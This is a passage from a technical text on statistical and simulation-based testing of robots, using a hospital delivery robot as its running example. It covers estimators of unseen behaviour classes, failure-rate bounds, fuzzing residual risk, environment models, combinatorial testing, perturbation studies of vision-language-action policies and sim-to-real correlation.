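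De Gelder and colleagues leave a numerical measure of completeness to future research. They also point out that a vehicle has to cope with the conditions it meets, which may differ from the operating domain its maker declared. An engineer can track how quickly new scenario classes are added to a list, but can't count the missing ones without knowing what they are. If the last 500 deliveries added no new class, the list probably contains most of the common ones. Statistical methods can quantify how likely that is and how common a class has to be to count.

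### How many runs it takes to meet a rare class

Suppose that the robot shows a certain behaviour, such as dropping its box when a lift door closes on its arm, in a share p of its deliveries. If the deliveries are independent, the probability that one delivery does not show it is 1 − p, and the probability that n deliveries all fail to show it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see the behaviour at least once with confidence c, the engineer needs:

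1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ c, which gives n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 deliveries (p = 0.001) and a confidence of 95%, n is 2,995. The engineer's 1,000 deliveries would have had about a 37% chance of missing it. When p is small, n is close to 3/p, so a behaviour ten times rarer takes about ten times as many runs.

This calculation is for a single class. Finding every class is the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get at least one of each kind of coupon. If the robot had 20 behaviours that each occurred once in 1,000 deliveries, a test of 2,995 deliveries would miss one of them on average. A test of 5,989 deliveries would be enough for a 95% chance of seeing all 20.

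Hauer and colleagues applied this idea to driving scenarios in 2019. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) describe and use the method in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. They start with the known categories and their frequencies, add an imaginary category with a chosen frequency, and scale down the others so that the frequencies still add up to 1. A computer then draws categories at random until every category, including the imaginary one, has come up, and repeats this many times. The result is the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the repetitions. If a real data set has at least that many scenarios, Roßberg and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that it contains every category more frequent than the imaginary one. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the simulation adds only one unknown category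 and there may be several.

Roßberg and colleagues also used the highD recordings. They trained a neural network on 9,841 three-second traffic scenes, each with up to nine vehicles, and kept another 4,217 scenes to test it. The network sorted similar scenes into categories by itself. They trained it three times to get catalogues of different sizes and calculated how many scenes each catalogue would need.

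| Categories in the catalogue | Scenes needed if the unknown category is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

In the last column, the size of the catalogue hardly matters, and all three results are close to the 299,572 that the formula gives for a single class. In the first column, the requirement rises almost eightfold when the catalogue grows from 64 to 128 categories. Hauer and colleagues found that the number of categories made no difference, and Roßberg and colleagues say their own result contradicts this. The two findings may be compatible, because the earlier work used artificial data with 15 or 45 categories, presumably none of them much rarer than the imaginary one. In a finer catalogue of real traffic, some known categories are very rare, and these determine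 the total. A category with a single scene among 9,841 has a frequency of about 1 in 10,000, so it would require about 30,000 draws by itself.

The data set contains 14,058 scenes, which is enough for only one of the nine combinations in the table. Even that result applies to an altered version of motorway traffic, because Roßberg and colleagues balanced the data so that staying in lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common. They also describe their figures as approximations. They ran 100,000 repetitions, although their formula required trillions.

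A fine catalogue needs far more data than a coarse one, but a coarse one puts dissimilar scenes in the same category and relies more heavily on the uniformity hypothesis. Roßberg and colleagues know of no reliable measure for finding the best size.

The engineer also has to choose p before doing the calculation, and the data don't determine how rare a class must be before the hospital can ignore it. If the robot makes 100 deliveries a day, a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 deliveries will occur every ten days on average.

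### The chance that the next run is new

The Good-Turing estimator avoids this choice by using the rare classes that have already appeared. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher (*When To Stop Fuzzing*, in The Fuzzing Book). Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied it to software testing through an analogy with ecology, in which each test run is an animal and each class of behaviour is a species. Ecologists who collect insects in a rainforest never catch every species, so they have spent decades developing ways to estimate what they have missed. In one survey, cited in Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), 102 researchers took 66 person-years to collect 129,494 arthropods of 6,144 species from less than half a hectare of forest.

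The estimator divides the number of classes seen exactly once, f₁, by the number of runs, n. Suppose that 12 of the robot's 80 classes appeared exactly once in the 1,000 deliveries:

Û = f₁ / n = 12 / 1,000 = 1.2%

The probability that the next delivery will show a new class is therefore about 1.2%. If we removed one delivery from the records, its behaviour would be new to someone who had seen only the other 999 exactly when none of them showed the same class. This is true of 12 of the 1,000 deliveries.

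If class i has probability pᵢ, the probability that it is absent from n runs and appears in the next is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Summing this over all classes gives U(n), the probability that the next run shows a new class. The expected number of classes seen exactly once in n runs is the sum of n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all classes. Dividing that by n gives U(n − 1), the probability of seeing a new class after n − 1 runs, which is almost the same as U(n) when n is large. The derivation works for any number of classes and any set of probabilities.

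The number of classes seen exactly twice, f₂, helps to estimate how many classes are still missing. Böhme uses Chao1, a formula from ecology that, in a large sample, adds f₁² / (2f₂) to the number of classes seen so far. If eight of the robot's classes appeared twice, the formula gives 144 / 16 = 9 missing classes and a total of 89. The engineer has then seen about 90% of the classes, but these account for about 98.8% of deliveries because the missing classes are rare.

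A further formula predicts the return on more testing. If f̂₀ is the estimated number of missing classes, the expected number of them that will appear in m more runs is:

f̂₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n·f̂₀ + f₁))ᵐ]

Another 1,000 deliveries should reveal between six and seven of the nine missing classes and reduce the probability of a new class to about 0.3%. The hospital can decide whether that is worth another ten days of supervised work.

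Böhme demonstrated these estimates with a fuzzer, a program that tests other software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. He ran it on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files, and counted each path through the code as a class. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated probability that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was below 1 in a million.

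The estimated total number of paths was less stable. The figures after 12 hours imply a total of about 6,370, but after a week the estimate had fallen to 5,408, and the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths. At 12 hours, the method estimated that the fuzzer had found 77.6% of all paths, but using the later total would raise that 12-hour share to about 91%.

An estimate of the total can also be far too low. If the robot had a million further behaviours, each with a probability of one in 100 billion per delivery, the engineer's 1,000 deliveries would almost certainly show none of them. These behaviours would raise the probability of seeing a new class on the next delivery by only 0.001 percentage points, so the Good-Turing estimate would still be roughly right even though the estimated total left out a million behaviours.

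An older objection to any such extrapolation comes from the computer scientist John Rushby, who argued in 1992 that software behaves discontinuously, so tests provide little information about cases that nobody tested. A bridge, by contrast, responds smoothly to changes in load, so engineers can load it at a few critical points and draw conclusions about the rest. Böhme replies that the species estimators don't assume continuity, because they treat each class as separate and use only counts. This is a good reply about the probability of new classes, but it doesn't show that a new class will resemble the old ones or be harmless.

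Residual risk is the probability that the next run will reveal a failure when none has appeared so far. Böhme connects it to the Good-Turing estimate by treating a failing run as a separate class from a similar run that succeeds. If no delivery has failed, any failure would be a new class, so the probability of a failure can't exceed the probability of seeing a new class. For the hospital robot, that puts the residual risk at no more than about 1.2%.

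This limit can be higher than necessary when one run contains several classes. If the robot enters a storeroom for the first time and shows five new behaviours there, that one delivery adds five to f₁. The ratio f₁/n then estimates the number of new classes per run, which is at least as large as the probability that a run contains a new class. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) makes this distinction for software, where reaching one piece of code often means reaching others.

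### When earlier results steer the tests

Forecasts can also be far off when past results influence the choice of tests, as they do in Böhme's fuzzer, AFL. It keeps inputs that reach something new and produces variations of them, so a single lucky input can open up a whole region of the program. The formula, however, assumed that later inputs would come from the same distribution as earlier ones. After ten minutes, the tests had run 70.5% of the program's statements, and the formula predicted 71.7% for the 15-minute mark. The actual figure was 83.3%. The forecasts were much better later in the test, when progress had slowed. After one hour, the formula predicted 87.6% for the two-hour mark, which is what the fuzzer reached.

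Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. As the fuzzer learns which inputs are promising, it becomes more likely to find a given error. An estimate of risk based on the whole history can therefore be too low, and according to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), Böhme and colleagues showed that existing methods significantly underestimated the risk. The same study describes a method that accounts for the bias and reduced the average error by 35–77% when predicting how long a fuzzer would take to reach a target discovery rate.

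Many robot tests are adaptive too. For example, the guided program in Hawkins and Alexander's experiment never simulated two maps from the same cell of its grid. The Good-Turing estimate from those maps would be a 100% chance that the next map falls in an untested cell, even though many new random maps would have fallen in cells already tested. An engineer can avoid this problem by using guided tests to look for faults and a separate random sample to estimate what is missing.

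Even without adaptive bias, it is hard to check how accurate these estimators are, because nobody knows how much of a large program is reachable. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose two tests for 12 of them. The first would use large artificial programs, generated so that their reachable parts are known in advance. The second would use 32 real programs and group the same results into time intervals of different lengths, such as 15 minutes and an hour. If the estimated total changes much with the interval length, the estimator is probably unreliable. An engineer could apply the second test to the hospital robot by counting classes per delivery and then per day.

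### How often the robot fails

An estimate of the failure rate requires only a count of runs and failures, together with a test oracle that can tell them apart. If the robot fails with probability q, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still consistent with the results at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the formula for finding a rare class, solved for the frequency instead of the number of runs. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), gives the limits as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. The hospital robot's 400 passes give a limit of about 0.75%, which still allows three failures every four days at 100 deliveries a day. The limit applies to the hospital only if the 400 scenarios were a random sample of the robot's real work.

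If all 1,000 deliveries succeeded, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, well below the 1.2% from the Good-Turing estimate. The two figures are consistent because new behaviour may be harmless. When the oracle recognises every failure, the 3/n rule is the better way to estimate that limit. The Good-Turing estimate is also useful because it indicates how often the robot will do something nobody has yet examined, including things the oracle may wrongly pass.

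Comparing two policies takes more trials than many studies run. According to Gao and colleagues, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials for each policy, with a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% chance of missing one that does. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that most studies use roughly 20 to 40 trials. With 20 trials per policy, the worse policy can easily look better. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites an example in which an observed gap of 18 percentage points still left more than a one-in-ten chance that the policy that scored higher was the worse one.

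Simulation can replace some of the real trials. Badithela and colleagues run a small number of trials both on a real robot and in simulation, and many more in simulation alone. To estimate the robot's real average score, they take the average simulated score and add the average difference between the real and simulated scores in the paired trials. In one experiment, they tested a robot arm on 60 real objects paired with digital copies and on up to 700 additional simulated objects. The real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method saved just over 25% of the real trials. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved just over 20%. When they tested that policy only from the three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared.

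Another way to save trials is to give partial credit and stop as soon as the result is clear. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, compare an old and a new policy by keeping a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, with scores r₀ for the old policy and r₁ for the new one, they update it:

X(n+1) = [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)] × X(n)

The factor ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each result counts. If X reaches 20, the testers stop and conclude that the new policy is better. If the policy is no better, X has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the testers can check after every trial without raising the risk of a false positive above 5%.

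In tests on existing data, the method needed about 45% fewer trials than a fixed plan of 50 per policy and task on real robots, and 70% fewer than a fixed plan of 200 in simulation. In one simulated fruit-sorting task, it took 18 trials per policy with partial credit, compared with 77 for the best method that used only success and failure. Part of the saving depends on how many trials the fixed plan allowed, and some comparisons reached no conclusion. Partial credit helps show which policy does better on average, but it doesn't help find rare collisions.

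### Why testing alone cannot show a very low failure rate

Halving the failure rate to be demonstrated doubles the number of failure-free runs needed. To show with 95% confidence that the hospital robot injures someone in fewer than one in a million deliveries, the hospital would need about three million deliveries without an injury. At 100 a day, this would take 82 years. If one injury occurred along the way, the hospital would need about 4.7 million deliveries in total.

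For a limit of one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, the rule requires 30,000 hours without any. A single robot would need almost three and a half years of continuous work to complete them, but a fleet of 96 could do it in 13 days. All 96 would have to run the same policy throughout, in surroundings like those where the hospital intends to use it. The fleet that Yu and colleagues studied received new weights several times a day, so its hours would be split among many policies.

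Engineers can also make rare failures more frequent in simulation. Gao and colleagues describe methods of searching for disturbances that cause a failure. A related method, importance sampling, generates dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality and gives each result less weight to compensate. If slippery floors are 100 times as common in the tests as in the hospital, each failure on a slippery floor counts as a hundredth of a failure. This can greatly reduce the number of runs needed, but the engineer has to know how often the hospital's floors are slippery, and the simulator has to reproduce what happens when a wheel slips. The estimated failure rate therefore depends partly on these assumptions, and the simulated runs provide no evidence for them.

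Running more tests doesn't correct a faulty oracle. Böhme makes this point about security testing, where a statistical guarantee covers only the kinds of error that the testing tool can detect. If the hospital's oracle doesn't check whether samples stay upright, three million deliveries without a recorded failure will give no evidence about how often blood spills.

### What the estimates take for granted

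All these calculations assume that the runs are independent, but deliveries on the same day share staff, parked beds and perhaps a dirty camera lens. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks for robots, jobs follow one another without a reset, so a part that the robot misplaces in one job affects the next. Treating the jobs as independent would make the results look more certain than they are, and the study recommends counting whole runs instead.

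The effect can be large even when the dependence is weak. Suppose the robot makes 100 deliveries a day for ten days, and the outcomes of any two deliveries on the same day have a correlation of 0.05. The standard correction divides the total of 1,000 deliveries by 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05, or 5.95. The 1,000 deliveries therefore give about as much information about the failure rate as 168 independent ones.

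The estimates also hold only if the distribution of events stays the same. A sample from July contains no Christmas trees in the corridors and few patients with flu. In scenario testing, the distribution may never have matched the hospital's, because an engineer or a program chose the values. If half the test scenarios involve a blocked doorway, the estimates describe a hospital where half of all deliveries meet one. A situation that the test generator cannot produce has a probability of zero in every calculation, however common it is in the hospital.

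The engineers must agree on the classes too. Over the same 1,000 deliveries, an engineer who files every visitor under "person in corridor" will see far fewer new classes than one who separates visitors by clothing, speed and walking aid, so their values of f₁ could be very different. A low estimate may mean that the tests have missed little or that the classes are too broad to show what they missed.

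Finally, the policy must stay fixed. It can be random, since the estimates allow the same situation to produce different actions, as long as their probabilities stay constant. Böhme distinguishes this from a program that carries something over from one test to the next, so that its probabilities change. He suggests restoring the program and everything around it to the same state before each test. For a simulated robot, this means reloading the weights, stored skills and memory. The estimates then describe that saved copy, and they apply to the working robot only while the two remain the same.

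### Repeating the estimate every night

The engineer can't add Tuesday's runs to Monday's without evidence that the nightly update left a behaviour unchanged, because the runs may come from different distributions. The engineer therefore needs 2,995 runs with each new policy to have a 95% chance of seeing any given behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 deliveries, or 89,850 runs for 30 nightly updates.

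At five minutes each, the runs for one update would take about 250 hours. Even with ten free hours a night, the hospital would need 25 robots doing nothing else to finish them in one night. The fleet that Wang and colleagues described would be still harder to test because its robots received new policies while they were working.

The 95% also applies to each night separately. If every new policy behaved dangerously in 1 of every 1,000 runs, the chance of catching the behaviour on all 30 nights would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. For a 95% chance of catching it every night, the engineer would need 6,370 runs a night, or 191,100 a month.

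Checking only for large drops in the success rate takes far fewer runs. To notice a fall from 70% to 60%, an engineer can test each new policy 356 times and compare it with the previous one, which takes 10,680 runs over 30 nights. This would catch an update that made the robot much worse at gripping, but would usually miss one that made it hit a drip stand once in 1,000 deliveries.

Even the larger numbers of runs are practical in simulation, because 25 simulators running at normal speed could make the 2,995 runs in ten hours. The more closely the simulated beds, visitors and lighting resemble those in the hospital, the more reliably the results apply there.

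## Why the surroundings are hard to model

A simulated hospital contains only what somebody has put into it. Before a simulator can run thousands of deliveries overnight, an engineer has to describe the corridors, beds, visitors and lighting in a form that a computer can generate, vary and repeat. This simplified description is called the environment model. The engineer also needs it to calculate coverage, because a program can list every situation that a model with a few features can produce, which nobody can do for a real hospital.

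The simplification limits which faults the tests can find. If every door in the model is either open or shut, no amount of simulation will show how the robot handles a door that is ajar.

### The world and its representation

*RoboVAST* distinguishes the world (w), the real place where the robot will work, from the environment representation (e), which contains only the features that the test designers model, vary and control, such as the floor plan, obstacles, friction and lighting. Every simulated test takes place in e. If e doesn't include reflections, a matt floor and a polished floor are identical in every test, even though the robot's cameras would record very different images of them in w.

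The framework defines the full test space, Q, as the product of three dimensions:

Q = d_S × d_E × d_T

Here d_S contains the configurations of the robot system, such as its sensors and software settings, d_E contains the environments, and d_T contains the tasks, such as the start and goal of a journey. With 3 sensor settings, 200 corridor layouts and 50 delivery routes, the hospital robot would have 30,000 combinations. Some are impossible because the layout blocks the route, so the framework excludes them and calculates coverage as a share of the rest.

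The coverage score depends on how finely the designer divides each feature. A corridor can have any width, so the designer has to pick a few. If the designer picks three widths and the tests include all three, the tests cover 100%. If the designer adds 97 more widths in between, the same tests cover 3%.

The developers used the framework to test a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, with standard navigation software and a laser scanner. They simulated it on five maps, one from a real university building and four artificial, including a hospital-like lobby. They varied the paths, the obstacles, one software setting, and the noise and gaps in the laser readings. This gave 5,480 scenarios, each run 20 times. A cluster with up to 1,920 processors simulated about 1,800 hours of driving in roughly seven hours.

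| What the robot had to do | Scenarios | Successful runs | Share of failures in scenarios that failed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the planned path | 1,816 | 98.1% | 35.1% |
| Keep track of its position despite noisy or missing laser readings | 1,792 | 82.8% | 32.8% |
| Keep a minimum distance from obstacles | 1,872 | 61.2% | 94.0% |

Repeating the scenarios showed which failures an engineer can easily reproduce. Almost all the distance failures came from scenarios that failed every time, typically because there were many obstacles or one appeared suddenly. When laser readings were poor, two-thirds of the failures came from scenarios that the robot sometimes completed, so running each scenario once would have missed many of these failures. Failures clustered at corners, in doorways and near walls, which were not simply the places where the robot drove most often.

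A run failed if the robot came closer to an obstacle than a set distance, which included 5 centimetres for braking, so the 61.2% does not mean that the robot hit something in the other 38.8% of runs. The percentages leave out runs in which the system failed to start. The remaining 89,739 runs are about 18% fewer than the 109,600 that 20 runs of every scenario would give. This exclusion makes sense for a test of navigation, but a laboratory waiting for blood samples would count a robot that never sets off as a failure.

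The environment model behind these results was simple. Every added obstacle was a cube, including the "dynamic" one, which appeared one or two metres in front of the robot. The doorway failures are probably relevant to a hospital, where doorways are just as narrow. The tests provide no evidence about visitors who hesitate, step aside or walk towards the robot.

### How quickly the scenarios multiply

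If an engineer describes the hospital with ten factors, such as corridor width, lighting, floor friction and number of visitors, and gives each factor five values, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible scenarios. At one simulated minute each, about the average length of a run in the TurtleBot experiments, a single simulator running in real time would need 18.6 years to run them all.

At the rate reported in *RoboVAST* for a large cluster, running every scenario once would take about 26 days, and running each one 20 times would take about 17 months. Every additional factor multiplies the total by five, so with 15 factors instead of ten, even a single run of each scenario would take about 226 years.

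N-way testing avoids most of this work. Any two of the ten factors have 25 combinations of values, so covering every pair takes at least 25 tests. Ten factors need a few more, because 25 tests can cover every pair for at most six factors of this kind, but 50 tests are more than enough and would take less than an hour. This saving depends on one or two factors being enough to trigger a fault. Any three factors have 125 combinations, and 50 tests can cover at most 50 of them, leaving at least 60% untested.

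The main evidence for this assumption comes from conventional software. Between 1999 and 2004, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied which combinations of conditions made programs fail. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most failures, and all or nearly all involved no more than six. For example, a fault might appear only when the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2, and a pairwise test set would find it. NIST calls tests of all 4-way to 6-way combinations "effectively exhaustive" because in several studies they found every fault that exhaustive testing found. For the ten hospital factors, 6-way coverage would take at least 15,625 tests, or about 11 days on one simulator.

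N-way coverage counts only the factors on the engineer's list. If the list leaves out wall colour, no N-way test set will reveal that the robot's policy fails to detect a doctor whose white coat blends into a white wall.

It is also unclear how well the rule applies to learned policies. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested vision-language-action models on simulated tasks with disturbances such as a changed viewpoint or different lighting, both singly and in pairs. If two disturbances acted independently, a policy that succeeded 90% of the time with one and 80% with the other would succeed 72% of the time with both. Actual success rates with pairs differed strongly from such predictions and tended to be lower. Tests of single disturbances are therefore a poor guide to combinations, but the experiment does not show whether testing pairs is enough.

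*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) describes a harsher protocol, which applies six disturbances to the same run. They affect the camera position, the lighting, the arm's starting position, image quality, movement accuracy and the wording of the instruction. Such a run shows whether a policy copes with all six at once, but after a failure the tester still has to find out which disturbances caused it.

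Another problem is that nobody has written down what the robot should do in each automatically combined test. *OGAM* combined actions with objects to produce instructions, so each instruction needed a label of feasible, infeasible or hazardous. The robot should stop safely when an instruction is infeasible, and it may be wrong for the robot to follow a hazardous one even if it can. A language model proposed the labels, and people checked them.

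### Camera images as test inputs

Ten factors with five values each are few compared with what a camera can record. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. Each value has 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images is:

256^150,528 ≈ 10^362,507

Most of these images are noise that no camera will ever record, but no known rule picks out exactly the ones that a camera in a hospital could record. Dividing the images into classes pixel by pixel would create too many classes to test. Even if the engineer distinguished only light pixels from dark ones, there would be 2^50,176 classes, or about 10^15,104.

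Engineers define test classes by features that people can name, such as "one person in a narrow corridor with normal lighting", but the robot's policy may respond to other features. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), policies that picked up objects did better when the instruction used wording common in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. Two instructions that mean the same thing to a person can therefore belong in different test classes.

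The position of the camera can matter even more. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested three policies on 1,000 simulated tabletop tasks, first with the usual view and then after moving the camera before the robot started. One policy, X-VLA, succeeded in 68.2% of the tasks with the usual view but only 1.3% with the camera moved. Another, HiMem-WAM, fell only from 72.5% to 68.8%. When the researchers moved the camera a quarter as far, X-VLA succeeded in 36.0% of the tasks.

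An engineer who kept the camera fixed in the environment model would have learned almost everything about HiMem-WAM's performance on these tasks but missed X-VLA's greatest weakness. The features the model needs therefore depend on the policy, and the engineer may not know which they are until after the tests. In the hospital, refitting the mast camera at a slightly different angle might change the robot's behaviour more than filling a corridor with beds would.

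### What static scenes hide

Many simulated tests set up the scene before the robot moves and don't change it afterwards. In a hospital, however, a porter may take a box just as the robot reaches for it.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of such changes with 8,000 pairs of simulated runs. Both runs in a pair begin with the same task, starting state and random seed. In the second run, the simulator repeats the robot's actions from the first until the gripper comes close to an object involved in the task. It then makes one change, such as moving the target or its destination, shifting the camera, adding noise to the image or introducing an obstacle. Because the two runs are identical up to that moment, comparing their outcomes shows the effect of the change.

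After a change, the success rates of all 14 policies fell, by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. The changes caused failures in 20.8% to 56.1% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded, depending on the policy.

The two measures can rank policies very differently. SmolVLA had the smallest drop in percentage points but the largest share of broken runs, because it succeeded in only 26.1% of runs without a change. MolmoAct2 had the smallest share of broken runs. Of the 6,427 runs in which it succeeded without a change, it failed 1,336 with the change. It also succeeded with the change in 264 runs that it had failed without it.

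Moving the target lowered the success rate most for 11 of the 14 policies. Image noise lowered it most for two others, including Fast-WAM, which fell from 43.4% to 0.3%. Results also varied within each type of change. The researchers used two fixed settings for each type, and the success rate of the policy π0.5 after a camera shift differed by 35.6 percentage points between them. The two settings used different tasks, so the setting alone may not explain the difference. An engineer who treated "camera shift" as one class would still have averaged two very different results.

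Static tests would have revealed some of these weaknesses. In the camera experiment, X-VLA did better when the view changed halfway through the task (12.4%) than when it was different from the start (1.3%), probably because it had already come close to the target. But in 84 of the 3,000 cases in that experiment, a policy succeeded with both the old view and the new view and failed only when the view changed during the task, so static tests of both views would have missed the failure.

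The researchers did not run the same check for moved targets, so it is unclear how many of those failures depend on timing. Some of the broken runs were probably borderline cases that a small disturbance could push either way. For example, HiMem-WAM lost 66 successes and gained 67 when the view changed during the task.

Taking new images more often did not solve the problem. These policies plan several actions at a time, so a robot may finish an outdated plan before it processes a new image. On a smaller set of 800 pairs, the researchers varied the number of actions between images for four policies. X-VLA succeeded in 10.8% of the changed runs when it took a new image every two actions, and in 39.2% when it took one every 16. For every policy at every setting, the changes reduced success by at least 11 percentage points.

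Scenario languages can describe events that depend on what the robot does. For example, a scenario can make a porter's hand move when the gripper is within 18 centimetres of the box. But each event the engineer adds brings two more factors to vary, the event itself and its timing.

### Full models, scenario libraries and simulated people

Engineers could include moving people and other robots by using classical model-based testing, in which they write a single model of all the behaviour that the system may show and generate the tests from it. *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications* argues that this is impractical for a group of robots that make their own decisions, because the model becomes too complex, the robots' choices are too unpredictable for a fixed sequence of test steps, and robots may join or drop out during a test.

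The paper proposes a library of smaller scenarios instead, each describing only the behaviour that matters for one purpose. In its example, a command centre sends several rovers to recover goods from a dangerous area. The test passes if enough rovers arrive before one deadline and enough return with goods before another. The software chooses the next test step while the test is running, so nobody has to predict which rovers will get stuck. This approach needs much less modelling, but someone still has to establish that the library includes all the relevant behaviour, which the paper leaves to a separate validation step.

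Testing robots that work closely with people also requires a model of the people. *Model-Based, Coverage-Driven Verification and Validation of Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) borrows a method from microchip design called coverage-driven verification. A generator produces tests, automatic monitors check whether the requirements are met, and engineers use the coverage results to decide which tests to generate next.

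They applied the method to a robot that hands an object to a person. The robot should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand near it and is pulling on it. In the simulation, the person was a floating head and hand, and the sensors worked perfectly.

In 55 of 100 random tests, the simulated person never gave the signal that activates the robot, and the robot did not release the object in any of them. The researchers therefore used model checking, in which a program explores every state of a simplified model to check whether a property holds. When the property is that an event can happen, such as the robot releasing the object, the program returns a sequence of steps that leads to that event. The researchers removed the robot's steps and used the rest as a script for the simulated person. Four tests made this way triggered all 11 monitors, whereas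 the 100 random tests had triggered nine. In one of the four, the robot also collided with the person at more than the permitted 250 millimetres per second.

A person who follows a script in a test cannot adapt to what the robot does. In *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) generated the tests with belief-desire-intention agents. Such an agent has goals, beliefs about its surroundings, and plans that it selects based on those beliefs. In their example, a person assembles a table and asks the robot for up to four legs. If the agent representing the person believes that it is bored, it may abandon the task.

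The agents had 38 possible beliefs, which gives 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, sets of beliefs. A learning algorithm searched for the sets that exercised the most plans and settled on a selection after about three hours. The resulting tests covered as much of the robot's code as tests from sets the researchers chose by hand.

In a second study, *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) compared the agents with model checking and random tests. The agents' tests ran 92% of the code in a table-assembly task and 86% in a home-care task, where a robot fetched food in a flat with a small dog. The agents took about six hours to build for the first task and three for the second, while the models used in model checking took 10.5 and 5.5 hours. The robot occasionally failed to decide in time whether to release a table leg. When the person was not ready to take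 the leg, only the agents' tests revealed this fault.

The results look different for a hazard that all three studies monitored, in which the robot closes its hand while the person's hand is too near.

| Study | Source of the tests | Tests | Tests that revealed the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over an object, 2015 | Random | 100 | 2 |
| | Random, but always activating the robot | 100 | 0 |
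| | Model checking | 4 | 0 |
| Table assembly, first 2016 study | Random | 100 | 20 |
| | Agents with beliefs chosen by hand | 138 | 12 |
| | Agents with beliefs chosen at random | 100 | 10 |
| | Agents with beliefs chosen by the learning algorithm | 134 | 11 |
| Table assembly, second 2016 study | Random | 160 | 31 |
| | Model checking | 160 | 2 |
| | Agents | 160 | 4 |

Random tests revealed this hazard most often in both 2016 studies, even though they were worse at completing the task. This is probably because a simulated person who acts at random has a hand in the way more often than one who follows the task sensibly. Real people behave in both ways, so a tester needs both sensible and erratic visitors in the simulated hospital. An engineer who judged the tests by code coverage alone would have little reason to include the erratic ones.

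These are old results on small programs. The robot's control code had fewer than 300 lines, and the engineers could model its decisions because they had written them as a list of states, which a vision-language-action model does not have. The researchers also generated all their tests before the simulation started. In the second 2016 study, they say this is suitable when the models of the robot and its surroundings do not change, and they expect robots that learn to need tests generated during the run.

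### From the simulator to the corridor

Even a detailed model of the environment produces results about a simulated robot rather than a real one. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, lists friction, mechanical wear, materials that bend and imperfect sensors among the things that simulators reproduce badly. It also reports that realistic models of moving people are often infeasible. The same simulator may also give different results on different computers.

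Researchers can measure the gap between a simulator and the real world by running the same policies in both. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that realistic images are not enough to show that a simulator is reliable. One common measure is the correlation between simulated and real success rates. Another is the mean maximum rank violation, which looks at pairs of policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. It finds the largest difference in real performance among each policy's misranked pairs, then averages these differences over all policies. A score of zero means that the simulator ranked every pair correctly.

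Recent simulators do well on these measures. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.911 and a rank violation of 0.018. In *MolmoSpaces*, the correlation was 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real tasks. The correlation was also positive for opening and closing things, but those estimates were less certain because there were fewer real trials.

Some simulators are themselves neural networks, which generate the next camera image from the robot's last action. *RoboWorld* (2026) used one to test eight policies in 100 GPU-hours, and its ranking closely matched one from real robots. Engineers don't have to build each scene in such a simulator by hand, but they also have no list of the features it includes. Tests of its accuracy may also be limited to situations similar to those in its training data. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*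 (2026) compared simulated and real runs from 20 starting positions per task, all drawn from the simulator's training distribution. It found strong correlations, but these are weak evidence that the simulator would be accurate in a corridor unlike any in the training data.

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still get their success rates wrong. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real success in all but one case, although the comparison between policies still held. Such a simulator can identify the better of two policies when the difference is large. But it could not show whether the hospital robot meets a limit of one failure in 1,000, because an error of 7 to 14 points is 70 to 140 times that rate.

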